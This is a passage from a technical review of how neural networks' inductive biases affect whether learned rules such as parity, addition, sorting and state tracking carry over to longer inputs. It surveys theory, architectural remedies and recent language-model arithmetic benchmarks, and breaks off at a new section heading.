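When several functions fit the training examples, the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) cites a result by Abbe and colleagues about networks trained on Boolean functions and tested on inputs very unlike the training inputs. In this setting, certain networks learn the "minimum degree interpolator", the polynomial of lowest degree that fits the training data. The degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any one term.

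Take a rule with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each equal to 1 or −1, whose answer is x₁·x₂. In every training example x₁ is 1, so the answer is always equal to x₂. Any function of these inputs has the form

f(x₁, x₂) = c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₁x₂.

Suppose a model with output c₀ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₁x₂ must learn the product x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are each 1 or −1, but the training data only includes inputs with x₁ = 1. The model fits this data whenever c₀ + c₁ = 0 and c₂ + c₃ = 1. On an unseen input, where x₁ = −1, it then outputs 2c₀ + (c₂ − c₃)x₂, while the right answer is −x₂. The fit of lowest degree is x₂, with c₂ = 1 and the other coefficients 0, and it is wrong on every unseen input. A preference for small squared coefficients would instead give c₂ = c₃ = ½ and an output of 0 on every unseen input, which favours neither answer. Only a bias towards the product would give the right answers.

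A programmer who saw the same examples would probably write "return x₂" too, so this example does not separate a network's idea of simplicity from a programmer's. Parity does. Suppose that the training data contain every string of n bits with at most ten ones, where n is larger than ten, and that the answer is 1 for even and −1 for odd. Exactly one polynomial of degree ten or less fits these data. For a string with k ones, its value is

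1 − 2·C(k, 1) + 4·C(k, 2) − … + 1,024·C(k, 10),

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from k. Up to k = 10, this is the full expansion of (1 − 2)^k, so it gives the right answer. At k = 11 the expansion needs another term, −2,048, which the polynomial lacks. It therefore gives 2,047 instead of −1, and a string with an odd number of ones counts as even. The short program for parity fits the same data and never fails.

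Hahn and Rofin found that transformers trained on part of a table tended to learn functions with lower average sensitivity than the true rule. Average sensitivity is closely connected to degree, so this tendency is related to a preference for low degree, though nobody has shown that every network has that preference. If we write a Boolean function as a polynomial in inputs of 1 and −1, its average sensitivity is the sum, over all terms, of the squared coefficient times the number of inputs in the term. The average sensitivity of x₁x₂ is 2, and that of x₂ is 1.

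Simplicity can also mean a short running time. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, asked which tasks an infinitely wide transformer can learn in a way that still works on larger problems. They say a transformer captures a task if, after training on small problems, it needs only a few extra examples to reach the same accuracy on larger ones. The number of extra examples may grow with the logarithm of the increase in size, so going from size 100 to 10,000 may take twice as many as going from 100 to 1,000. Capture is a weaker requirement than length generalisation, which allows no extra examples. Davidovich and Ringel allow them partly because attention spreads out over longer inputs, so even a correctly learned method may need slight adjustment.

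An infinitely wide transformer can represent extremely complicated functions, so any limit on what it captures must come from its inductive bias. Davidovich and Ringel prove such a limit by estimating how long it takes to calculate the trained network's answer. For the kind of training covered by the first result, this time grows roughly as T³ for a problem of size T. If the network captured a task, this calculation would be an algorithm for it, so the network cannot capture a task if no algorithm that fast is right on nearly all typical problems. If very wide finite networks behave like infinite ones, the limit falls to roughly T².

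In experiments, transformers captured sorting and continuing a repeated pattern. On average, they also captured searching for a three-token string, although individual runs varied. They failed to capture the parsing of context-free grammars, as the theory predicts. But they also failed to capture shortest paths and maximum flow through a network, even though both problems have algorithms fast enough to fall within the bound.

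The bound therefore rules out some slow tasks but does not explain most of the failures in this report. Parity takes one short step per symbol and addition takes one per column, far below either limit. A program can also be simple in the sense of being short and still take a long time to run. Chatterjee and Sudijono give a program of a few lines that tests whether n is prime by multiplying every pair of numbers from 2 to n, which takes about n² steps.

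### Objectives that do not reward the rule

Since the exact rule often has a short program, one remedy would be to reward short descriptions directly. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that this works under certain conditions. They take data generated by a program in a simple language with loops, conditions and basic arithmetic, and convert the program into a ReLU network whose weights have a short compressed description. They then show that, with high probability, the network with the shortest description among those that fit the training data has a low error rate on new inputs from the same range.

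The proof relies on counting. There are fewer than 2^(s+1) descriptions of at most s bits. A network with an error rate above ε passes n random training examples with a probability of at most e^(−εn). The chance that any such network with a short description fits all the data is therefore less than

2^(s+1)·e^(−εn).

With about 70,000 training examples, there is only a 1% chance that any network describable in at most 1,000 bits fits them all but has an error rate above 1%. The correct network fits every example, so if it can be described in at most 1,000 bits, the shortest network that fits is also within that limit and almost certainly has an error rate below 1%.

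When a network classifies numbers up to N as prime or not prime, its expected error rate after n examples is at most a constant times (ln N)/n. Only about one in ln N of these numbers is prime, so a network that always answered "not prime" would be right most of the time. Classifying the primes themselves accurately requires n to be much larger than (ln N)², which is about 190 for N = 1,000,000. Chatterjee and Sudijono note that these guarantees do not extend to longer inputs, since the networks and the test numbers are both limited to a fixed range.

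Lan and colleagues found that the exact solution is not the optimum of standard losses, even with the usual penalties on the weights, but is the optimum of an objective based on description length. For example, suppose that each string consists of some a's followed by the same number of b's, and that after each a there is a 50% chance of another one. If the longest training string has ten a's, then a b follows every tenth a in the data. A language model that predicts b with certainty at that point has a lower training loss than one that follows the true rule and gives b a probability of 50%, so perfect optimisation would produce a model that stops at ten a's.

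An objective based on description length adds the bits needed to describe the network to the bits needed to encode the data with the network's predictions. An exception that raises the probability of b after ten a's from 50% to 100% saves one bit for each string with ten a's. If only one or two strings are that long, describing the exception takes more bits than it saves, so the exact rule has the lower total.

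Penalties on large weights can also favour the wrong solution. A network can hold a bit for any number of steps by repeatedly replacing its state s with tanh(2s), but if the weight is 1 or less instead of 2, the state slowly fades to zero. With a weight of 1, a state that starts at 1 is still about 0.19 after 40 steps, which may be enough for every training string, but it is only about 0.05 after 500. A penalty on the squared weight is four times as large for 2 as for 1, so if both weights work on the training strings, it favours the one that lets the state fade. A penalty on description length would be about the same for 1 and 2, and larger for a number like 1.0037.

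A better objective may make the exact rule the best solution, but it does not make that rule easier to find, so gradient descent may still be unable to reach it. Description length changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and the theorem on prime numbers assumes that someone has already found the shortest network.

### A shortcut that hides the search

In the path-star task, a model reads the links of a graph in random order and has to write the arm that ends at a given target. The objective and the search problem are hard to separate in this task. In one of Frydenlund's examples, the graph has 12 arms, the start is node 29, the target is node 2, and the right answer is 29, 12, 6, 59, 2.

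Under teacher forcing, the standard training method, the model predicts each node after reading the correct earlier nodes, not its own guesses. It can therefore predict 59 by looking up which node follows 6. The start and the target are in the question, so they are easy to copy. Only node 12 requires a search, because every arm looks alike from the start node. The model has to trace the links back from 2 to 59, then to 6, then to 12.

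A model that guesses the first node and uses the shortcut for the other four has a loss of ln 12, or about 2.5, on the first node and almost none on the rest. The correct solution would remove this loss, so the objective rewards it. But all the reward comes from a single prediction that requires several steps, and learning just one of those steps does not improve the prediction.

Frydenlund argues that the cause is too much supervision, since seeing the correct earlier nodes makes most of the answer too easy to predict. With the standard setup, small transformers failed even on nine-node graphs after 100 million training examples. Hiding some of the earlier nodes made small graphs learnable. It trains the model on parts of the search. For example, if node 12 is hidden, the model can predict node 6 by tracing two links back from the target, which is most of the search it needs to predict node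 12. These shorter searches give the model intermediate goals, as the slope labels did in the image experiment.

The shortcut cannot be the whole cause of the failure. Models also learned the task when the links within each arm appeared in order, even though the arms were still mixed together and the shortcut still worked. A random order of links makes the search harder to carry out because each position in these models receives information only from earlier ones.

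Most of Frydenlund's successful changes kept next-token training. This contradicts the general claim of Bachmann and Nagarajan, who introduced the task in 2024 and took the failure as evidence that next-token training is not sufficient for planning. Frydenlund's results do not show that the problem disappears at scale, because he used at most five arms and 15 nodes per arm, and learning became harder as the graphs grew.

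### Deep learning as a search for simple programs

Despite these failures, training finds a solution that works in many other cases. Zach Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, proposes that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple programs that explain the data, where a program is a computation built from small reusable parts. He says the idea is not original to him and that many researchers already hold some version of it.

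Furman's model is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible program, gives shorter ones more weight, and predicts with those that fit the data. No computer can carry it out, and even its known approximations take exponential time. Furman suggests that gradient descent achieves something similar in reasonable time, in a way nobody yet understands.

The most direct evidence comes from inside trained networks. Besides the trigonometric method for modular addition, Furman cites work by Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which the network builds from simpler shapes. Furman adds that a search for simple programs would explain why networks that can memorise random labels still generalise from real ones, since only the real labels have a short explanation. Networks with different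 architectures, trained on the same images, also often develop internal representations that a linear map can convert into one another.

Furman acknowledges that the clear examples are rare and do not prove that networks always learn this way. Other evidence fits this account less well. Gatmiry and colleagues changed which sorting algorithm a network learned by slightly changing the size of its random starting weights, so a preference for simple programs does not determine the outcome by itself. The arithmetic heuristics in language models have reusable parts, but together they do not form anything like the short program for column addition.

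Furman describes two gaps in the hypothesis. One is that nobody has defined what a program is in a continuous space of weights. Suppose one setting of the weights implements program A and another implements program B. Moving gradually from the first to the second changes the network's behaviour continuously, with no obvious point at which A becomes B. The function the network computes does not identify the program either, because a lookup table and the trigonometric method can give the same answers.

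Furman looks for a solution in changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged. For example, if a neuron never becomes active, some of its weights can change without any effect, and the network behaves like a smaller one. A network whose weights can change in many such ways may therefore contain a simpler program than its number of weights suggests. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, studies how this freedom affects learning. But simplicity measured this way may not match program length. Hahn and Rofin proved that transformers that compute parity are highly sensitive to small changes in their weights, even though a very short program can compute parity. A bias towards insensitive solutions would therefore work against learning parity.

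It is also unclear how gradient descent finds good programs when it can only follow local changes in the loss. Furman speculates that simple programs lie on downhill paths to more complex ones, so training can build a program in stages. The experiments with slope labels and hidden nodes are consistent with this, since both tasks became learnable once the training signal rewarded intermediate stages. The parity of a large hidden subset has no such stages, because a nearly correct subset scores no better than a random one.

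A commenter on the essay raised parities and the image experiment as cases where a compact solution exists but networks do not find it quickly. They also noted that networks can learn the parity of k hidden bits out of n in roughly n^k steps, close to the computational limit. This agrees with the bound on gradients. There are only 4,060 ways to choose three positions out of 30, so the variance can be as large as G²/4,060, compared with about G²/10⁹ when the subset can have any size.

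Furman agreed that parities are easy for an ideal learner that weighs all possible programs and hard for gradient descent. He added pseudorandom functions as a stronger example. They have short programs but look random to any fast test, and standard cryptography relies on this. Training that takes a reasonable number of steps cannot learn them in general, because if it could, it would break that cryptography. Gradient descent can therefore approximate Solomonoff induction only on some kinds of program, and the hypothesis does not yet specify which.

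Another commenter questioned the term "simple programs" and argued that Furman should say networks prefer simple functions. The commenter's reasoning was that all networks of a given architecture have the same number of weights, so their descriptions are equally long, and that accuracy on new inputs depends only on the function the network computes. Furman replied that training acts on the weights and not directly on the function. Two networks that compute the same function can have different gradients and so develop differently with further training. The commenter also observed that architecture and data preparation affect generalisation, which a universal preference for short programs would not explain.

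A third commenter, who had worked in a program-synthesis lab, objected that the title uses "program synthesis" to mean something different from its established meaning. The term normally refers to practical methods for generating programs from specifications or examples, such as the constraint solvers in TerpreT. The distinction matters because those solvers succeeded on small exact tasks where gradient descent failed.

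The hypothesis that networks prefer short programs is hard to apply to discrete rules, mainly because a program's length depends on the language. As a participant in the discussion pointed out, changing the language can make a complicated function look simple. Parity takes a few lines in an ordinary programming language but has no program in C-RASP, so a transformer that prefers short programs in a language like C-RASP could fail on parity without contradicting the hypothesis. The hypothesis can predict which rules a network will learn only if the language matches the network. RASP-L and C-RASP are attempts at such a language for transformers.

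## Which changes to architecture, data or output format help learned rules carry over?

If training favours rules that a network can express as short programs, a designer can change the network's basic operations or restate the task so that the rule needs a shorter program. Researchers have changed how networks mark positions, how many steps they compute, what they keep between steps and what they write before the answer. Such changes often build in part of the rule, so a good result on longer inputs is stronger evidence of learning if training still had to find most of the rule.

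### Showing which digits belong together

In the simplest positional encoding, a transformer has a separate learned vector for each position. If no training input is longer than 40 symbols, the examples never influence the vector for position 41, so its values are still arbitrary when training ends. Encodings based on a formula or on distances between symbols avoid this, but longer inputs still produce values that did not occur in training.

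He and Wu (2027), in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, prove that this problem arises more generally. If a network's answers depend on a position, a count or any other quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, then another network exists that behaves identically on all the training inputs but answers differently on some longer one. This is the quaddition argument with position in place of the size of the numbers.

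They also trained transformers to reverse strings of up to 40 bits, using an encoding based on distances. The networks made no errors at length 40 but were guessing by length 50. Unfamiliar distances do not fully explain this failure. The string came first, followed by one placeholder for each answer symbol, so the k-th answer had to copy the symbol 2k − 1 places back. Training covered distances of up to 79, and only the last ten answers for a 50-bit string need longer distances. If the network had guessed only those ten, it would still have got about 90% of the symbols right. The extra positions must also have disrupted answers that needed only familiar distances.

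One general remedy is to draw training positions at random from a much larger range, so that no test position is new, but this is not enough on its own. He and Wu cite a comparison by Ruoss and colleagues of eleven positional encodings, some of which drew positions from 1 to 2,048. After training on lengths up to 40, the best transformers got 95.1% of symbols right when reversing longer strings, but only 64.5% in binary addition and 52.6% in parity, where guessing gives 50%.

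Addition also requires the network to pair digits of the same place value. When a plus sign separates two n-digit numbers, these digits are n + 1 places apart, which is 21 places for 20-digit numbers and 101 for 100-digit numbers. A network that has learned to pair digits 21 places apart will therefore pair the wrong ones when the numbers are longer.

Abacus embeddings, which McLeish and colleagues introduced in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024), number the digits within each number instead of across the whole input. When two numbers to be added are written with the units digit first, their units digits get the same vector, their tens digits share another, and so on. During training, the numbering starts at a random point, so the vectors for high positions also get trained. Networks trained on sums of up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy at 100 digits.

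Cho and colleagues use a similar idea in *Position Coupling* (2024). They give the same position number to matching digits in the two inputs and the answer, so the digits to combine are always at distance zero. Their networks, trained to add numbers of up to 30 digits, generalised to numbers of 200 digits.

Both methods supply the column alignment, which is a large part of the procedure for addition. The model still has to learn to add two digits and a carry. The letters in Zhou and colleagues' sums and the signposts in Kraus and colleagues' traces put similar information into the text itself. The designer has to work out the alignment again for each new task. Long multiplication has no single alignment to supply, because every digit of one number multiplies every digit of the other.

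### Repeating the same layers

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers repeatedly, so it can spend more steps on a longer input without more weights. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) examines how two such designs work on longer inputs and why they eventually fail. Fan and colleagues' design runs the block once per input symbol and adds the original input again before every pass. Kohli and colleagues' design reads the input only once. It uses a random number of passes in training, and the user chooses the number at test time.

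In the main task, the network received a starting entity and a list of relations to follow from it. Each relation linked one entity to another, as "employer of" might link a person to a company. The training inputs had at most 12 symbols, enough for 11 steps, and the researchers gave the network only the final answer to learn from. The networks were small, with three layers in the repeated block, and used no positional encodings.

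Fan and colleagues' design stores the current entity at the position where the answer will appear. Each pass selects the next relation and updates that entity. Liang and colleagues could read the correct entity from this position after every pass, even on inputs of 15 symbols.

The network appears to mark which relations it has already used. When the researchers replaced the 14th relation's internal vectors with ones from after it had been used, the network usually skipped that relation, and accuracy at that step fell from 93.8% to 9.4%. They then added the average difference between the vectors of unused and used relations, measured at positions 5 to 11. Accuracy returned to 93.8%, so a marker learned at familiar positions still worked beyond them.

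On inputs of 30 symbols, however, this network got only 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. It was then run separately on the first 20 symbols, and the vector that held the current entity was copied into the longer run. This raised accuracy on the same steps to 83.6%. The number of steps was the same in both cases, so the extra symbols had damaged the stored entity, possibly through dispersion.

Kohli and colleagues' design instead stores each new entity at the position of the relation that led to it, so the computation moves along the input. With this design, a stored entity can become unusable. Liang and colleagues could still read one early entity correctly in 96.9% of cases after additional passes, but the network's score for the next step had dropped from 0.650 to 0.038. More computation can therefore reduce performance if the network does not use an intermediate result in time.

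Both networks showed little sign of recovering from their mistakes, and errors became more likely as the chain grew longer. Accuracy over n steps therefore declines faster than p^n, the accuracy expected if each step had the same probability p of being correct.

Looping gives a network a suitable number of steps but does not determine what it does in each one. How well looping works depends on the task and the design. Fan and colleagues' design generalised in all six versions of the entity task, while Kohli and colleagues' design generalised in only three. The two designs differ in several ways besides the number of passes, so this comparison does not show that the number of passes explains the difference in results.

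Success on longer inputs also does not prove that a looped network carries out every step. In another task, the network repeatedly multiplied a number by the next input, added 1 and took the remainder after division by a fixed number. Suppose that number is 50 and the next two inputs are 10 and 5. Whatever the current number s is, the result is

5(10s + 1) + 1 = 50s + 6,

which leaves a remainder of 6. Everything before those two inputs has become irrelevant, so a network can often answer correctly by using only the end of a long list. Liang and colleagues could recover the earlier intermediate results only weakly in this case, even though the final answers were right. No such loss of information occurs in the entity task or when the divisor is prime, and both designs generalised less often with prime divisors.

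### Exact states between steps

The looped networks pass continuous vectors from one step to the next, which allows errors to build up. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) tests replacing the vector with one of a few exact states after every step. The paper uses insertion sort, which takes each number in turn and swaps it to the left until the number before it is no larger.

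The researchers first examined a standard graph network trained to predict the intermediate states of insertion sort as well as the final order. It learned to predict the final order, but largely without following the intermediate steps. They tested this by applying the part of the network that normally produces the final answer to its internal vectors partway through the computation. For 32 of 64 lists, this gave the sorted order after only four steps, whereas insertion sort needed 14 or 15.

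In their own network, each place in the list has one of six roles, such as holding the number being moved or the number to compare it with. After every step, the network converts its vectors back into these roles and discards any other information in them. Trained only on lists of 16 numbers, it sorted every test list of 64 and 128 numbers. A random list of 128 needs about 4,000 swaps, so a network that made one uncorrected error per 1,000 swaps would sort only about 2% of such lists.

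The designers supplied most of the procedure, so the network had to learn only when to swap and how the roles change. They allowed numbers to move only between neighbouring places, gave the network the result of every comparison and defined the six roles. In training, they also provided the correct roles and values at every step. Despite this help, the network sorted none of the lists, even at length 16, without an additional training target that indicated when each insertion was finished.

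The network may still fail on much longer lists because it detects the end of an insertion using softmax attention over all the links between neighbours. A list of 16 numbers has 30 such links and a list of 128 has 254, so attention could eventually become too dispersed to pick out the relevant ones.

In the more general memory that He and Wu built, a recurrent network can move several counters forwards or backwards, or reset them to zero. It can look up what it recorded the last time a counter had its current value, but it never receives the value itself. To reverse a string, it moves a counter forwards as it reads, then backwards as it answers, looking up one symbol at each step. Longer strings produce higher counts but no new kind of decision. A handwritten version of this procedure has only eight different situations, all of which already occur with strings of two symbols.

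The researchers trained this network on the 15 tasks from Delétang and colleagues' study, using inputs of length up to 40, and tested it on lengths 41 to 500. Each task had three runs of up to six attempts, and the researchers selected attempts only by accuracy at the training lengths. Of the 45 runs, 30 got at least 99% of symbols right at those lengths, and 27 of these also did so on longer inputs. With the same data, 12 of 19 successful LSTMs generalised, and none of 19 successful transformers did.

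The new network solved nine tasks, including string reversal and binary addition, which neither LSTMs nor transformers solved. Its advantage comes largely from its memory, since Delétang and colleagues' best networks with a tape had already solved both of those tasks.

He and Wu also tested whether the matches between counter values have to be exact. Gradient descent needs smooth changes, so for most of training each counter holds a blend of several values, which is gradually sharpened into one. When they left the counters blended, all 15 runs still learned to handle inputs of the training lengths. But at length 500, accuracy fell to between 48% and 71% on the four tasks that required looking up earlier symbols. An approximate match is stronger for close values than for distant ones, so it gives the network information about distance. Longer inputs contain distances that did not occur in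 training.

Switching to exact values only after training can also lose the solution. In another experiment, He and Wu omitted the final part of training, in which the network practises with exact moves. In 17 of 97 attempts, the blended version got at least 99% of symbols right at length 40 but the exact version did not. Of the 20 exact versions that did learn the training lengths, 19 generalised and the other missed the 99% threshold with 98.5%. For these networks, good results on short inputs were therefore strong evidence of success on long ones, which was not true of Zhou and colleagues' adders.

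A network with exact states can still learn the wrong rule. He and Wu trained networks to add binary numbers on inputs of at most 10 symbols, counting both numbers and the plus sign. These networks added correctly at the training lengths but got all 256 sums of 100-bit numbers wrong. Networks trained on inputs of up to 20 symbols got 99.2% to 100% of those sums exactly right.

Tests on short inputs can detect some wrong rules. A network that receives a count of its steps is tested on short inputs with the count shifted to values typical of long ones. On modular arithmetic, the shift changed 33% to 55% of the answers, and these networks also failed at length 500. On reversal and two other tasks, it changed almost no answers, and the networks were perfect at length 500. Position information is therefore harmless if the network learns to ignore it.

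### Writing out the intermediate steps

Addition can be easier for a model if it writes the last digit of the answer first. If it starts with the first digit, it has to work out all the carries before writing anything. For example, changing 4,999 + 5,000 to 4,999 + 5,001 changes the first digit of the answer from 9 to 1.

Starting with the last digit makes the carry easy to recover from the digits already written. If the two digits being added in the previous column sum to anything other than 9, they determine the outgoing carry by themselves. If they sum to 9, a carry goes out only if one came in, in which case the model wrote 0 there instead of 9. The next digit therefore depends on only five visible digits, two in the present column and three in the previous one, however many columns the carry has passed through. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues found that carries did not make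 errors more common.

A scratchpad applies the same idea to other tasks by splitting one long computation into short ones. But it also makes the text longer, and the model must find the right symbols in it at each step. The less successful of Kraus and colleagues' two parity formats had this problem.

Even correct, detailed steps can reduce accuracy. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models to decide whether statements in propositional logic are true. These statements combine simple claims with words such as "and" and "implies". Some models learned to write a formal proof before answering, and others learned to answer immediately. Both kinds were trained on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median and tested on statements with longer proofs.

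Writing proofs generally helped when the statements were varied and the proofs fairly short, but models that answered immediately did better when the statements were similar and the proofs long. Their advantage reached 50 percentage points for a model with 7 billion weights on one set of problems, where it had to decide whether some pigeons must share a hole when each can use only certain holes. Models writing proofs often failed because they never finished them.

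These proofs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, even though fast matching algorithms can decide whether every pigeon can have its own hole. By requiring a proof, the designer committed the model to a slow method. A scratchpad can make a task harder if it prescribes the wrong procedure.

Tong and colleagues also studied a simpler task, in which very small transformers had to decide whether one symbol led to another in a set of separate chains. Networks that answered immediately generalised less well as the number of chains grew. Networks that first listed the symbols of a chain did not have this problem, but they needed more capacity for long chains. When the chains doubled in length, these networks needed vectors about four times as long, compared with twice as long for networks that answered immediately.

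The network did substantially better on distant pairs when it listed the whole chain every time than when it stopped at the target symbol. A complete list is equally long for near and distant pairs, so the test did not require longer lists than training had, and the test inputs stayed similar to the training inputs.

In both tasks, the researchers supplied the correct steps and the answer was yes or no. The results may not apply to models that develop their own chains of thought through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers.

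### Moving to harder problems in stages

A designer can also extend the training data without changing the network or the output format. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to add short numbers, had it solve slightly longer sums, and then trained it again with its own answers included. By repeating this process, they extended addition from 10 digits to 100.

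The method needs some length generalisation to start with. A network that fails at 11 digits after training on 10, as Zhou and colleagues' adders did, would produce useless answers for the next round.

Errors can also accumulate from one round to the next, so on some tasks Lee and colleagues removed suspiciously short answers or kept only those on which several models agreed. If three models each get 5% of sums wrong, independently of one another, at least two are wrong on only about 0.7% of sums, so a majority vote removes most of the errors.

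Voting does not help when all the models have the same fault. Most of Price and colleagues' decimal adders, for example, began to fail at nearly the same carry length. Such models could all give the same wrong answer, and the next round of training would use it. This method does not require the designer to supply the rule, but the designer must know how to rank problems by difficulty, and length alone may be the wrong measure.

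### Whether general remedies are enough

One could object that in the position coupling and insertion sort results, the networks only complete a program the designer had nearly finished. Mylonas and Spyropoulos acknowledge the trade-off and leave finding the discrete states and signals automatically to future work. For a task like sorting, a designer who can supply this much could write the whole program.

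Looping, random positions and training in stages are more general remedies because they do not depend on the rules of addition or sorting. He and Wu used the same network and training procedure for all 15 tasks. Wei argues that in any system that generalises, each update must depend only on nearby symbols, the same rule must apply everywhere, and small errors must die out as the system returns to definite states.

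He and Wu's results support the claim that networks need definite states, at least for tasks that require them to look up their past. But the results count against the claim that every update must be local, because He and Wu's network can retrieve a record from any distance in a single step and still generalises. The memory required also depends on the task. He and Wu's procedure needs k − 1 counters to sort k kinds of symbol. None of their 15 networks with fewer counters learned even the training lengths. For each number of kinds they tried, one run in three with enough counters sorted perfectly at every test length.

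General remedies also leave more of the search to gradient descent. He and Wu wrote a procedure by hand that evaluates arithmetic expressions with brackets using one counter. Their network had three counters, yet it did not learn the task in any run, even at the training lengths. Training the network directly on the intermediate steps might help, as it did for insertion sort, but the designer would have to know those steps in advance.

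## Do large language models still fail in this way?

As of late 2026, whether large language models still fail in this way depends on how they work out the answer. Small models that must answer without writing out steps still get most products of two three-digit numbers wrong. The best models that write out their steps can multiply 20-digit numbers, but they make occasional mistakes in very long sums and lose track of variables that change many times. A model can also write a program and run it, so that an interpreter does the calculation exactly, though the program may still be wrong.

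### Answering at once

Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems, ranging from single digits to three digits by four. The models could write only the answer, and they got between 25% and 61% of the problems right. Accuracy fell quickly as the numbers got longer. Google's Gemma 4 E2B solved 40% of the problems with two-digit numbers but only 2.6% of those with three-digit numbers.

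The wrong answers were often close to the correct ones. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by 1.1% on average. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct digit 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random errors. Heuristics that each capture one property of the answer, like those Nikankin and colleagues found, could produce such errors. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models.

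*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) proposes a stricter measure than average accuracy, the "zero-error horizon", which is the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. A model with 99% accuracy on the 100 products of numbers up to 10 would be expected to miss one, so its horizon would be below 10. The paper found that larger versions of Qwen2.5 had longer horizons. Their wrong answers were also more often off by an exact multiple of 10, as they might be after a slip in long multiplication, and having to carry digits reduced their accuracy more than that of smaller versions. Larger models may therefore use something closer to the written procedure, but without executing it reliably.

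Large language models may fail to apply a rule even when they are given it. *EnvSimBench* (2026) gave seven large models the state of a simulated environment, an action, and the code that determines what the action does. The models had to answer without a thinking phase. When the action changed the state, they gave the correct new state only 10% to 23% of the time. GPT-5.4 correctly predicted the environment's response to the action 75.7% of the time, but the new state 22.7% of the time.

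### Long arithmetic with written steps

Multiplication became a standard example of this failure after Dziri and colleagues published *Faith and Fate* in 2023. In their tests, GPT-4 correctly answered 59% of problems multiplying two three-digit numbers, 4% with four-digit numbers and none with five-digit numbers. When they trained GPT-3 on many multiplication problems, it did almost perfectly on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones.

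Models released in 2025 still had trouble with addition. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested several of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most made a noticeable number of errors when adding 20-digit numbers, even though the scoring accepted a reply if any number in it was the correct sum. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

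In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested newer models on 31 October 2026. Each model had one attempt at each of 220 random problems, 20 for each length. The models reasoned before answering, and could use up to 32,768 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined. The description of the setup mentions no tools. The table shows how many of the 20 problems some of the models solved exactly.

| Model | Sums, 100 digits | Sums, 300 digits | Sums, 1,000 digits | Products, 6 digits | Products, 10 digits | Products, 20 digits |
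|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 19 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 18 | 9 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 14 | 7 |

The 2023 results on multiplication therefore no longer describe the best models, whose remaining errors are all in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The tests from 2023, 2025 and 2026 used different settings, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from better networks and how much from longer reasoning.

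Many of the other failures happened because the model ran out of tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran out on 17 of the 18 longest sums it failed, so its score is weak evidence of whether it can add. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 finished every wrong answer well within the token limit. Those answers had between 1 and 637 wrong digits and looked just like the correct ones.

GPT-6.1 Sol got three of the 40 longest sums wrong. Those 40 sums have 26,000 columns in total, so it failed about once per 9,000 columns, not far from the one wrong digit in 5,000 made by the best of Zhou and colleagues' small adders. But an answer with hundreds of wrong digits is unlikely to come from isolated slips, since leaving out a single digit while copying would shift all the digits after it.

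Twenty correct answers out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The test also provides almost no evidence about long carries, because with random numbers, the chance that any of the 20 longest sums contained a carry that passed through eight columns is less than one in 10,000.

### Keeping track of a changing state

Current models do worse when they have to follow values through a long series of changes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduced StateBench, which tests four kinds of change:

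- A variable keeps its first value.
- A new value replaces the old one, as in x = 4.
- The new value depends on the old one, as in x = x + 5, with the result reduced modulo a fixed number.
- Two variables swap values.

All four versions of a problem come from the same sequence, so they have the same number of variables and updates. The longest problems have 64,000 updates.

The paper tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four did well when values stayed fixed or were simply replaced. Their accuracy on additions and swaps fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The paper's main description of this test doesn't mention tools or a limit on reasoning, so it is unclear how much it would have helped the models to write out more steps.

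Replacing a value erases earlier mistakes, so if the last instruction for x is "x = 4", a model can ignore everything that happened to x before. But if x starts at 4 and then increases 1,000 times, missing one increase makes the final value wrong. Additions and swaps are therefore highly sensitive in the sense that Hahn and Rofin studied. Tracking swaps among five or more objects is probably outside TC0, but tracking additions is inside it, so the TC0 limit cannot explain both failures.

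Programs contain both easy and hard cases. The paper measured how many execution steps in some short Python functions could affect the final output. The functions formed two clusters, one where very few steps mattered and one where most did.

The smaller open models in the study were also sensitive to wording, and handled the same series of updates much better in one familiar test format than as instructions for filling in spreadsheet cells. Two versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion weights reached about 90% accuracy on replaced values, but did no better than chance on swaps at any length, even in the best of six formats.

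Models can also struggle with short problems in an unfamiliar notation. *PermuFormer* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 150 problems about rearrangements of 5, 8 or 11 items. The models had an explanation of the notation and no token limit, but they could not use tools. All three reached only moderate accuracy, while a network trained specifically for these problems solved all the medium-sized ones.

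### Puzzles of growing size

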